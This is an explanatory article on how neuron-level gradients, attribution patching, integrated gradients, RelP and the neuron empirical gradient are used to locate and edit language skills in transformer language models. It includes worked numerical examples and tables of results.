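# Identifying language skills from neuron gradients and editing individual neurons in language models

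## What neurons, gradients and language skills are

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token is. Tokens are fragments of text, such as whole words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The model makes this prediction using hundreds of thousands of small computing units called neurons, or millions in larger models, and each neuron produces a number for every token the model processes. People have long wanted to know which neurons matter for which abilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes work from around 2015 in which researchers inspected neurons by hand in an older type of network and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

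Researchers want to locate language skills in neurons for both scientific and practical reasons. If a model's ability to handle sentiment or grammar depended on a few known neurons, an engineer could in principle adjust that ability without changing the rest of the model. Gradients make it possible to search for those neurons with little computation, because a computer can calculate them for all the neurons at once.

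### One token through one layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which means that they consist of a stack of similar layers. A token enters the stack as a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and this vector travels upwards from layer to layer. Researchers call it the residual stream. It is a running state, and no layer replaces it; each layer adds to it twice. An attention step brings in information from other tokens in the text. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP, also called the feed-forward layer) performs a calculation on this one token's state and adds the result. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the whole layer as a sum:

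state after the layer = state before it + attention output + MLP output

The neurons are inside the MLP. Each has its own set of input weights, and the layer multiplies these with the running state to get a single number, large when the state lines up with the neuron's weights. A nonlinear function then reshapes that number. The simplest such function, ReLU, turns every negative value into zero and leaves positive values as they are. What comes out is the neuron's activation. Finally the MLP's output matrix, which holds one column of numbers for each neuron, converts the activations back into a vector that fits the running state. The neuron's column is its output vector. Leaving aside a constant term, with *a* for activations and *v* for output vectors:

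MLP output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

One neuron's contribution is therefore aᵢvᵢ, its activation times its output vector. The activation changes with every token, while the output vector is fixed after training. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed an influential interpretation of this product, in which the input weights act as a key that matches a pattern in the text and the output vector holds the associated value, roughly the tokens that tend to follow that pattern.

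Most recent models use a gated MLP, usually of a kind named SwiGLU. *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes it as standard both in ordinary models and in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of many smaller MLPs. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set out what gating means for a single neuron. It has two sets of input weights instead of one, which yield two numbers, a gate value *g* and a linear value *u*, and the activation is

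a = Swish(g) × u, where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If g is 2, Swish(g) is about 1.76, so a linear value of 3 gives an activation of about 5.3, and a linear value of −3 gives about −5.3. The same neuron can therefore add its output vector to the running state in one context and subtract it in another. This means there are two different ways to "turn up" the neuron. Doubling the activation strengthens its current effect, whether it is adding or subtracting, while adding a fixed amount to the activation always shifts the running state in the same direction.

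Here, a neuron is an MLP unit read after the nonlinearity and before the output matrix. Some papers use the word more broadly, for an entry of the running state or of the MLP's output. Arora and colleagues give a reason to prefer the narrower sense. The nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, which somewhat favors lining up the model's internal distinctions with individual units, whereas the output matrix mixes the units together.

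Llama 2 7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, has 352,256 neurons, with 11,008 in each of its 32 layers, according to *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga, 2024). Llama 2 70B has about 2.3 million, with 28,672 in each of its 80 layers. The base version of BERT, an older and much smaller model used in many early experiments, has 36,864.

### What a gradient at a neuron is

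After the last layer, the model multiplies the running state by one more matrix to get a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To turn logits into probabilities, it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

Suppose a language model is given the text "The parents" and can continue it with only two words, "are" with a logit of 2 and "is" with a logit of 1. The probability of "are" is then e² / (e² + e¹), or 0.731. Suppose also that a neuron in the last layer has an activation of 2, and that each unit of its activation adds 0.3 to the logit of "are" and subtracts 0.1 from the logit of "is". Raising the activation from 2 to 2.1 changes the logits to 2.03 and 0.99, which raises the probability of "are" to 0.739.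 The probability rises by 0.0078 for an increase of 0.1 in activation, or 0.078 per unit. As the increase in activation approaches zero, this ratio approaches 0.079, which is the gradient of the probability of "are" with respect to the neuron's activation.

A neuron's gradient depends on the chosen output quantity and the input text. In the example, one neuron on one text has a gradient of −0.079 for the probability of "is" and 0.4 for the difference between the two logits. On another text, either gradient could differ in sign as well as size. The claim "this neuron has a high gradient" is therefore incomplete without the output and the inputs.

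The example was easy because the neuron fed directly into the logits. A neuron in layer 5 changes the running state that every later layer receives, so it affects the output along many routes. Backpropagation calculates the combined slope by working backwards from the output, multiplying the slopes of the steps along each route and adding up the results. Developers use it in training to find how each weight should change. Here the weights stay fixed, and the relevant slopes are those with respect to the activations.

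One forward and one backward pass through the model give the gradient at every neuron. Zhao and colleagues found that this took an average of 0.149 seconds on Llama 2 7B. They also measured neurons' effects directly by shifting their activations in small steps, which took about 100 runs of the model for a single neuron, token and prompt. However, a gradient describes the effect of a vanishingly small change in activation, so the estimate can be wrong for larger changes.

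### Turning a skill into a score

Researchers usually test a model for a language skill by collecting questions with known answers and counting how many the model gets right. The working definition of a skill is therefore accuracy above chance on a labelled task. For sentiment, the questions are film or product reviews and the answers are "positive" and "negative". Zhao and colleagues assembled 22 such tasks, from part-of-speech tagging to fact-checking and the detection of stereotypes, with up to 8,000 questions per task. They made every task multiple-choice, with one-token answers, and balanced the options so that a model that always gave the same answer would score no better than chance.

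Grammar can be measured more finely than by marking the model right or wrong. Arora and colleagues used minimal pairs, such as "The parents" and "The parent", where changing one word changes which verb form is correct. Some of their pairs put other words between the subject and the verb. After "The secretaries near the cars", the verb has to agree with "secretaries", and after "The athlete that the managers like", it has to agree with "athlete". They scored the model by subtracting the logit of the incorrect verb form from the logit of the correct one.

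Researchers work with such differences because they change smoothly, as logits and probabilities do. Accuracy on a single question jumps from 0 to 1 when the right answer overtakes the wrong one and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient is almost always zero and uninformative. Gradient studies therefore use the score of the correct token as a proxy for the skill, and a neuron can raise that score on every question without changing any answers.

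Arithmetic is similar in that a sum has one right answer, but researchers still have to choose how to write the problem. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines neurons for arithmetic written in symbols, ordinary text and computer code, because a neuron that matters for "7 + 5" may not matter when the same problem is written in words or code.

This scheme hardly applies to open-ended writing. An essay or a summary has no single correct next token, so there is no obvious quantity to take the gradient of, and any judgement of its quality covers hundreds of tokens together. Zhao and colleagues say they had not yet assessed text-generation skills. Barez and colleagues report a similar limitation across the field, where most methods for tracing a model's computation explain how it arrived at one particular token, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard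 to analyse.

Even within multiple choice, a good score may mean less than the task's name suggests. A model could label most film reviews correctly by detecting words like "awful" and "superb", but fail on irony. Whether a test measures what it is named after is called construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 benchmarks, found weaknesses in construct validity in nearly every paper. These weaknesses carry over to neuron studies. If a sentiment test measures the detection of emotional vocabulary, the "sentiment neurons" found with it may be neurons for that vocabulary.

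### Neurons with several meanings, skills with many neurons

A single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input, in which case it is called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, in a very small transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. Barez and colleagues set a stricter condition, requiring that the neuron be strongly active for two distinct concepts and that interventions on it affect the model's behaviour for both.

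Training produces neurons with more than one meaning partly because they can lower the average loss, the penalty that training reduces. Bricken and colleagues give a toy example. A model has one neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally common kinds of input, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron switches on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but must divide its probability equally among three tokens for the other inputs, so the loss is ¾ × ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron switches on for both A and B, the model always divides its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Larger networks may also use superposition, representing more distinctions than they have neurons by giving each distinction its own combination of neurons.

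Conversely, a single property may draw on many neurons. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found that information about some word classes, such as verbs, was spread across many neurons, while interjections depended on fewer. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe a similar finding from neuroscience. In recordings from the prefrontal cortex, experimenters could still read the details of a task from the population of cells after excluding the cells that were individually selective for those details. Hu and colleagues advise treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test, and do not conclude that single neurons are the wrong thing to study. That seems right, since some individual neurons do have a clear meaning and a measurable effect.

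The main alternative to neurons as a unit of analysis is the "feature" learned by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to re-express a model's internal values using many features, with only a few active at a time. Bricken and colleagues found these features easier to interpret than neurons, but *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on a standard set of tests and found the advantage minimal.

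### Predicting, causing and editing selectively

Saying that some neurons "carry" a skill can mean that their values predict the right answers, that they help produce those answers, or that editing them would change only that skill. Writers and readers easily confuse these meanings, but each needs its own evidence.

Prediction is the weakest evidence that a neuron is involved in a skill. To test it, researchers record the values of some neurons while the model works through a task, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the correct answer off those values. Neurons whose values predict the answer well are often called skill neurons. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Zhao and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a yes-or-no test of whether two sentences are paraphrases. The model answered 50 per cent of the questions correctly,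 no better than guessing, while a probe on its neurons' activations reached 86 per cent.

Showing that a neuron causes an output requires an intervention, which means changing the neuron's activation while leaving everything else as it was and checking whether the output changes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, treat this as a separate, higher level of evidence that even perfect prediction cannot provide, because something earlier in the network may drive both the neuron and the answer. They also caution that a successful intervention supports a claim only about the prompts and the kind of change tested, and does not show that the experimenters have found *the* mechanism.

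The two kinds of evidence can disagree. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, studied the 768 entries of the running state in a multilingual version of BERT, rather than its MLP neurons. They ranked these units by their relevance to grammatical attributes such as number and gender. Two of the rankings came from probes, and a third compared each unit's average value across the labels. The third was no better for predicting the attributes, but it picked out units that the model relied on more. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. The count could be read accurately from some values in the final layer, but replacing them did not change the model's answer. Replacing some values in the middle layers did change the answer, even though they revealed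 little about the count.

Selective editing has the strictest requirement. Antverg and Belinkov note in passing that, ideally, modifying the neurons should change the model's prediction only for the attribute in question. A neuron that clearly contributes to grammar can still fail this standard because it also contributes to something else. One benchmark can show that the target skill changed, but evidence that nothing else changed has to come from testing every other ability that researchers think to check.

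Even a component that causes a behaviour may not be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, examined 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, could complete correctly. For each fact, they garbled the subject of the sentence, restored the model's original internal values at one group of layers at a time, and measured how far the right answer recovered. A strong recovery suggests that the fact passes through those layers. They then rewrote the fact by editing the weights of a single layer. The success of the edit was almost unrelated to where the restoration had located the fact. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the causal measurements raised that to 94.8. The experiment covered facts and whole layers, so it cannot settle what happens with skills and single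 neurons, but it shows that engineers cannot simply assume that finding where a model computes something tells them where to change it.

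## What a gradient at a neuron can and cannot show

Most methods that use gradients to search for relevant neurons rest on one approximation, the first-order Taylor expansion. Let *m* be the output quantity of interest, such as the difference between the logits of "are" and "is", and let *a* be a neuron's activation on some text. If an experimenter changes the activation to *a′* and leaves the text as it is, then

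m(a′) ≈ m(a) + (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

Here ∂m/∂a is the gradient at the original activation. The approximation is a straight line through that point, but the model's true response may be curved. When the change is as large as switching the neuron off, the approximation can be far from the true response, and the gradient alone doesn't show how far.

### Three scores from one straight line

The simplest score is the gradient itself, which takes a single backward pass to compute. Ranking neurons by gradient ignores differences in how much their activations vary. A neuron with a gradient of 5 whose activation varies by only 0.01 can change the output by about 0.05, while one with a gradient of 0.4 and a range of 3 can change it by 1.2.

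Multiplying the gradient by the activation corrects for this at no extra cost. The result is the Taylor estimate of what the output would lose if the activation fell to zero:

gradient × activation = a × ∂m/∂a

The neuron in the earlier example, "The parents", had an activation of 2 and a slope of 0.4 for the logit difference, so its score is 0.8. Switching it off would lower the difference by exactly that amount, from 1 to 0.2, because this neuron feeds straight into the logits. For the probability of "are", the same calculation predicts a fall of 0.157, but the true fall is 0.181.

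The weak point of this score is its reference value of zero. A neuron with an activation of 2 on every sentence, singular or plural, can get a high score although it does nothing to tell the two apart. Attribution patching avoids this by taking the reference from a minimal pair:

attribution patching = (a − a′) × ∂m/∂a, where a′ is the activation on the other text of the pair

If the neuron's activation is 2 after "The parents" and −1 after "The parent", its score is 3 × 0.4, or 1.2. Swapping in the second activation would lower the logit difference from 1 to an estimated −0.2, which would change the model's answer to "is". A neuron with the same activation on both texts scores zero.

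Attribution patching approximates activation patching, which swaps the activation and runs the model again, once for every neuron at every token. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, activation patching would take 2.7 billion runs of Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*). Attribution patching takes only two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, which makes very large searches possible. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) scored every MLP neuron on 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They treat the scores as linear approximations and confirm them with ablations.

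Kramár and colleagues tested the shortcut in models of up to 12 billion weights. It was better than every other fast method they tried at finding the neurons with the largest true effects. They recommend ranking all neurons by its score, then patching the top candidates to measure their true effects. Patching rules out neurons with a high score and no effect, but the procedure can still miss a neuron with a large effect and a low score. They tested the ranking of neurons but did not check whether the estimated effect sizes were right.

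### Saturation

One cause of such misses is that the output curve can be nearly flat at the point where the gradient is measured. Suppose that a neuron adds 6 to a score that would otherwise be 0, and that a sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), turns the score *s* into a probability. At a score of 6, the probability is 0.9975 and the slope is only 0.0025, so gradient times activation predicts that removing the neuron would lower the probability by 0.015. The probability would actually fall to 0.5, a drop more than thirty times as large. For the score itself, the slope is 1, so the method correctly predicts a drop of 6.

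It is better to take gradients of logit differences than of probabilities because this avoids saturation in the final softmax. But attention weights and later MLP layers can saturate too, and Kramár and colleagues traced many of the misses in attention heads to attention weights that were already close to their limits. A logit difference also needs a sensible wrong answer to subtract, which some prompts do not have.

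Integrated gradients deal with curved responses by measuring the slope at several points between the two activations:

integrated gradients = (a − a′) × average of ∂m/∂a at *n* evenly spaced points from a′ to a

In the sigmoid example, ten points give an estimate of 0.42 and a hundred give 0.49. Each point requires one backward pass. Arora and colleagues used ten points, and they describe the method as computationally demanding and imprecise in deep models. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this kind of analysis, notes that the straight path between the two activations can cross saturated regions, where the slopes contribute almost nothing. With enough points, the method is exact for a neuron changed on its own, but giving every neuron its own path would require the heavy computation that gradients were meant to avoid. If all the neurons in a layer are changed together, the method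 is guaranteed to be exact only for the sum of their scores, not for each score.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep to a single backward pass but change what happens in it. The model runs forwards as usual. On the way back, the program holds certain parts of each nonlinear step constant at their current values, so that the rest becomes linear. Writing *ρ* for the slope that results:

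RelP = (a − a′) × ρ

Gradient times input can be zero even when a function's output is not. The Swish function in the gated MLP, which multiplies z by 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), reaches its lowest point at z = −1.28. The slope there is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, although the output is −0.28. RelP holds the factor 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) constant at its value of 0.22, and 0.22 × −1.28 recovers the −0.28. It also holds the divisor in the normalisation steps constant. Where two numbers are multiplied together, as the gate and the linear value are, RelP halves the slope for each. Without the halving, a product of 5.3 would give each factor a contribution of 5.3, for a total of 10.6.

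Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared plain attribution patching and RelP with activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences in which the model must name the person who receives an object. The table shows the correlations for the outputs of MLP layers.

| Model | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 |
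| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 |

Plain attribution patching scored only 0.006, but the test replaced the output of a whole layer at a time. Changes to single neurons are smaller, and a straight line probably fits them better, as Kramár and colleagues argue. The figure of 0.622 is more worrying, because the improvement was modest on Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the comparison. RelP also needs suitable rules for each type of model, and ρ is the gradient of a simplified model that matches the real one on a single input, rather than of the real model. The method still works well in practice for some skills, and Arora and colleagues used it to find small sets of neurons for verb agreement.

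### Backup and self-repair

Better slope estimates do not fix every failure. For example, an output might equal the larger of two neurons' contributions, max(3, 2.9). Only the first neuron affects the output, so gradient times activation gives it a score of 3 and the second neuron a score of 0. But removing the first neuron lowers the output by only 0.1, because the second neuron's contribution then sets the output. Removing only the second neuron does not change the output, and removing both lowers it by 3.

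The gradient overestimates the effect of removing the first neuron thirtyfold. But the ablation is also misleading, because testing the neurons one at a time would suggest that neither matters much. Integrated gradients with many points would give the first neuron a score close to 0.1, which matches the ablation and is misleading in the same way. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) describes the same problem using logic gates. Swapping corrupted activations into a normal run cannot fully recover an OR gate, in which either input is enough. Restoring normal activations in a corrupted run can, but it has trouble with AND gates, which need both inputs.

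Language models make up for missing parts, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, replaced the output of one attention layer at a time in a model with seven billion weights while it completed factual statements. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, changes in later layers restored about 70 per cent of the logit that the right answer should have lost. Some later attention layers contributed more than before, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's leading candidate, lowered it less. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also found self-repair when they removed single attention heads on ordinary text, though the amount varied greatly from token to token. In their worked example, a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but removing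 it lowers that logit by only 0.2 because the rest of the model makes up the other 0.3.

Some of this compensation needs no backup component. The last normalisation step divides the running state by its size, and removing a head tends to make the state smaller, which amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. Individual neurons also compensate. For one head they examined in Llama 7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least a tenth of the head's effect in over 40 per cent of cases.

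Self-repair can make a gradient misleading, depending on how the repair works. Suppose a component adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds in proportion by subtracting 0.7. Removing the component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3. Backpropagation adds up both routes and correctly gives 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. A proportional response therefore causes no trouble in principle, but a backup that switches on only after a loss, as in the max example, does not show up in the gradient.

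*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) presents evidence that self-repair is mostly proportional to the size of the intervention. The researchers had four models judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. They then moved these neurons in steps from their normal activation to their activation on the opposite statement, and measured what later neurons and parts of attention heads contributed at each step. Of the 81 units tested, 68 changed steadily, whereas a dormant backup would do nothing at first and then switch on. Straight lines fitted to three of the steps predicted the steps in between with a typical error of 9 per cent of the range. Most of the 68 were already working against the verdict in the intact model, so ablation only reduced their existing opposition. However, the study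 covers a single task, and the response levelled off when the researchers pushed the neurons beyond their activation on the opposite statement.

Even with proportional responses, a gradient can in practice miss a neuron whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, because a small error in either effect is large relative to their total. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10, but estimating the indirect effect as −0.99 shrinks the total to 0.01. Kramár and colleagues found neurons that attribution patching had missed for this reason. To correct for this, they repeat the backward pass once for every layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. The correction matters most for single prompts, because the cancellation tends to differ between prompts and averaging over many of them reduces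 the problem.

The evidence for dormant backups comes from attention heads in GPT-2 Small. After a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives away a drink, the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had identified three heads that supply the name and eight that can stand in for them. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three main heads lowers the margin between the two names by just 0.28, from 2.57. They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component. They then tested how well various scores ranked the eight backups above the model's other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores from the intact model, including attribution patching and a form of integrated gradients, reached between 0.58 and 0.67. Comparing each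 head's ablation effect before and after removing the three main heads reached 0.94.

A gradient-based version of that comparison did almost equally well, also at 0.94. The problem was therefore mainly that the gradients had been taken only while the main heads were in place. Anyone who suspects a backup and already knows which neurons to remove can remove them and compute the gradients again. It is less clear how common dormant backups are. Ahmad and colleagues examined the same circuit, and seven of the ten heads that they could test responded in proportion. A head can respond in proportion and still be hard to spot in a ranking from the intact model, so the two findings do not strictly conflict, but they suggest different answers to how often an ordinary gradient will miss something.

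### What the gradient of a probability contains

Many studies take the gradient of a token's probability, and some of what they find follows from the formula for probabilities and not from the neurons. Write z₁, z₂ and so on for the logits and pₜ for the probability of token *t*. Taking the logarithm of the formula for probabilities turns its division into a subtraction:

ln pₜ = zₜ − ln(sum of e^(zₖ) over all tokens k)

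Now let a neuron's activation change slightly, and let hₖ be the gradient of the logit zₖ with respect to that activation. The left side changes at the rate (∂pₜ/∂a) / pₜ. On the right, the first term changes at the rate hₜ, and the second at the average of all the hₖ, each weighted by its token's probability. Multiplying both sides by pₜ gives

∂pₜ/∂a = pₜ × (hₜ − h̄), where h̄ = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …

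For "are" in the earlier example, with logit gradients of 0.3 and −0.1, the weighted mean is 0.731 × 0.3 − 0.269 × 0.1 = 0.192. The gradient is then 0.731 × (0.3 − 0.192) = 0.079, as before.

The gradient therefore depends on the model's current confidence. With two possible tokens, the formula simplifies to p(1 − p) times the difference between the two logit gradients. If that difference is 0.4, the gradient is 0.1 when both tokens have probability 0.5, but only 0.004 when one has probability 0.99. The neuron's effect on the logits is the same in both cases. Within one prompt, the factor p(1 − p) is the same for all neurons, so it does not affect their ranking. Across prompts, it gives more weight to those on which the model is unsure. A classifier trained on such gradients therefore receives information about the model's confidence as well as about the neurons. Using log-probabilities removes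 the factor pₜ, but with two tokens the gradient still contains the factor 1 − p and shrinks as the model becomes certain.

Because probabilities sum to 1, their gradients sum to 0. If "positive" and "negative" share nearly all the probability on a sentiment question, a neuron that raises one must lower the other by almost the same amount. These opposite gradients are not evidence that the model has neurons dedicated to opposing the two answers. A neuron that raises the logit of "are" by 0.5 per unit and that of "is" by 0.1 has the same probability gradients, 0.079 and −0.079, as the neuron in the example, which raises one logit and lowers the other. Researchers have to look at the two logits separately to distinguish these neurons. The same applies to the slopes that Zhao and colleagues measured by shifting neurons, which are also slopes of probabilities.

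### Gradients on weights during training

The gradients on weights that drive training are easy to confuse with gradients on activations, because one backward pass can produce both. Let *d* be the gradient of the loss with respect to the running state after an MLP layer, a vector with one entry for each number in the state. For a neuron with activation *a* and output vector *v*:

gradient on the activation = v · d (multiply matching entries and add them up)

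gradient on the output vector = a × d

Gradients on a neuron's weights show how training would change the neuron, while gradients on its activation show how it affects the output now. If the activation is zero on a token, that token's gradient on the neuron's output vector is also zero, even if switching the neuron on would greatly alter the prediction. An active neuron can also receive a large weight update when small changes in its activation would make no difference to the prediction.

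*Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* describes early experiments with toy models, including an attempt to learn what neurons do from their training history. The experimenters trained a three-layer model with 12.2 million weights on Wikipedia articles and recorded how much each training example changed each weight, which took 882 gigabytes of storage. They kept only the largest changes and looked for words that were unusually common in the examples that caused them. This linked one neuron in the last layer to "war". Activations alone had not singled out that neuron. When the experimenters switched it off, the prediction changed in 56 per cent of the 232 cases in which the model predicted "war" either with the neuron or without it. Often the prediction changed to "war", so the neuron seems to have been suppressing the word.

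The method flagged 46 neurons and linked 23 of them to particular words, none of them in the early layers. The "war" neuron also changed predictions of "film" and "road" at similar rates. Training history can evidently be used to find a neuron that influences a word, but in this model the neurons found this way were not specific to a single word.

The size of weight gradients is a less reliable guide to importance. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small four-layer transformers to reverse or sort lists of numbers, then ranked their attention heads and MLP layers by the size of their weight gradients and by how much accuracy fell without them. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.72 for reversing and 0.27 for sorting, and in one of the ten sorting models the correlation was slightly negative. Part of the reason seems to be that components can cover for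 each other. In the sorting models, removing one of the components ranked too high by gradient size lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as a fourteenfold difference, but that ratio overstates how strongly the components cover for each other, because it compares the joint drop with the average drop for one component rather than with the sum of the individual drops.

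## Experiments that shift one neuron and measure the output

Neuron edits are much larger than the changes a gradient describes. Zhao and colleagues measured the effects of these larger changes by shifting activations directly and recording how the output changed. The version of their paper presented at ACL in July 2025 covers seven models: BERT base and large, Llama 2 7B and 70B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B.

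The prompts came from MyriadLAMA, a dataset that phrases each fact in many ways so that results depend less on one wording. In one prompt, the model has to fill the gap in "[MASK] is the capital of Japan". For each model, the researchers drew 1,000 prompts that the model already answered correctly with a single token. They then picked a neuron at random, shifted its activation by between −10 and 10 in steps of 0.2, and recorded the probability of the right answer at each step. Nearly all activations in normal use lie within 10 of zero.

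To turn these measurements into one number, they fitted a straight line to the changes in probability. With δ for the size of each shift and Δp for the resulting change in probability, the slope of the best line through the starting point is

NEG = (δ₁Δp₁ + δ₂Δp₂ + …) / (δ₁² + δ₂² + …)

This is the neuron empirical gradient, or NEG. Like an ordinary gradient, it is specific to one neuron, one prompt and one token. The neuron in the earlier "The parents" example has an NEG of 0.078 for shifts of up to 2, almost the same as its gradient of 0.079.

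### How straight the lines are

Zhao and colleagues counted a neuron as linear if the absolute correlation between shift and change in probability was at least 0.95 for shifts of up to 2. They tested 100 random neurons on each of the 1,000 prompts (200 for Llama 2 70B, because of its size). In six of the models, between 92 and 97 per cent of neurons were linear, but in Qwen2.5 7B only 65 per cent were. They do not explain why Qwen2.5 7B differed.

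A correlation of 0.95 is easy to reach. Shifting the neuron in the "The parents" example by up to 10 in either direction moves the probability of "are" from 0.05 to 0.99 along an S-shaped curve, and the slope at the top is about a thirtieth of the slope at the start. The correlation over that range is still about 0.97.

Most of the lines are also nearly flat. *Linear Effect of Neuron Activations in Transformer-based Language Models*, an earlier technical report by Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga from 2024, adds up the absolute gradients of all the neurons in each model. The totals imply an average of about 0.0035 per neuron in BERT base and one or two millionths in Llama 2 7B. Moving a typical neuron by 2 would therefore change the probability by about 0.7 percentage points in BERT base and by less than a thousandth of a percentage point in Llama 2 7B.

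Small effects on the output are hard to measure. In the 2024 experiments, random neurons in the Llama 2 models looked less linear over small shifts than over large ones, the opposite of what gradients predict. The researchers suspected noise and switched to the neurons with the largest gradients, which showed the expected pattern. By 2025, random neurons showed it too, in all seven models. Noise might still explain why some neurons in Qwen2.5 7B looked non-linear, but their responses might really be curved.

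It is less clear how linear the most influential neurons are. An appendix to the 2025 paper reports that, of the 100 neurons with the largest gradients on each prompt, 95.7 per cent are linear in BERT base, 87.6 in BERT large, 93.9 in Llama 2 7B and 92.1 in Llama 2 70B. *ニューロン経験勾配によるモデル出力の制御と言語知識表現の統合*, a Japanese conference version from March 2025, gives the same four figures but describes the neurons as randomly sampled, so one of the two descriptions must be wrong.

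Linearity alone is weak evidence of what a neuron does. Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range, and transformers consist almost entirely of smooth functions. The researchers picked neurons at random, without regard to the facts in the prompts, and found that in most models over 90 per cent of them were linear. A neuron that responds to commas could pass the test on a prompt about Tokyo. Evidence that a neuron is about Japan's capital would have to include a comparison, such as with its effect on the probability of "Paris" in a prompt about France.

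### Positive and negative neurons

Zhao and colleagues call a neuron positive if increasing its activation raises the probability of the right answer, and negative if increasing it lowers that probability. The two kinds were almost equally common, with the share of positive neurons ranging from 49.4 per cent in BERT large to 51.6 per cent in Llama 2 7B. The researchers conclude that an intervention has to take each neuron's direction into account, because raising all the chosen activations together would increase the right answer's probability through some neurons and decrease it through others.

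One would also expect an even split from neurons with no connection to the fact. A neuron raises the probability of "Tokyo" if it raises that token's logit by more than the probability-weighted average increase over all tokens. A neuron whose output vector points in a random direction would do so about half the time.

When Zhao and colleagues (2024) sorted all the neurons by the size of their slopes and added the slopes up, the total kept rising until they had included every neuron. They took this as evidence against decisive neurons, whereas some earlier work had attributed each fact to four or five "knowledge neurons". They proposed that a model's answer depends on a balance among many neurons, so that different combinations of activations can produce the same probability.

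The evidence that most neurons have some influence on a fact is stronger than the evidence that they share it evenly. A running total of non-zero numbers keeps growing until the last one is added, however unequal the numbers are. The slopes are in fact very unequal. BERT base has more than 1,000 neurons with slopes above 0.1, which is around thirty times the average. In BERT the slopes grow towards the top of the network, whereas in Llama 2 they peak in the middle layers, decline and then rise again at the very end. Layers with larger average slopes also tend to have more variation between neurons. A minority of neurons may therefore have most of the influence on a fact.

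### NeurGrad

Measuring every neuron's NEG directly would take far too many runs of the model. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked for a formula that would estimate the NEG from an ordinary gradient. They found that gradients closely matched the sizes of the measured slopes, with an average correlation of 0.96, but often had the wrong sign. Their method, NeurGrad, corrects the sign:

estimated NEG = gradient × sign(a), where sign(a) is 1 if the activation is positive and −1 if it is negative

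The table shows how well three methods' estimates correlated with the measured slopes, again for shifts of up to 2.

| Model | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | NeurGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | −0.891 | 0.736 | 1.000 |
| BERT large | −0.931 | 0.717 | 0.996 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.128 | 0.585 | 0.809 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.302 | 0.538 | 0.814 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.104 | 0.294 | 0.586 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.007 | 0.510 | 0.729 |
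| Llama 2 70B | 0.028 | not run | 1.000 |

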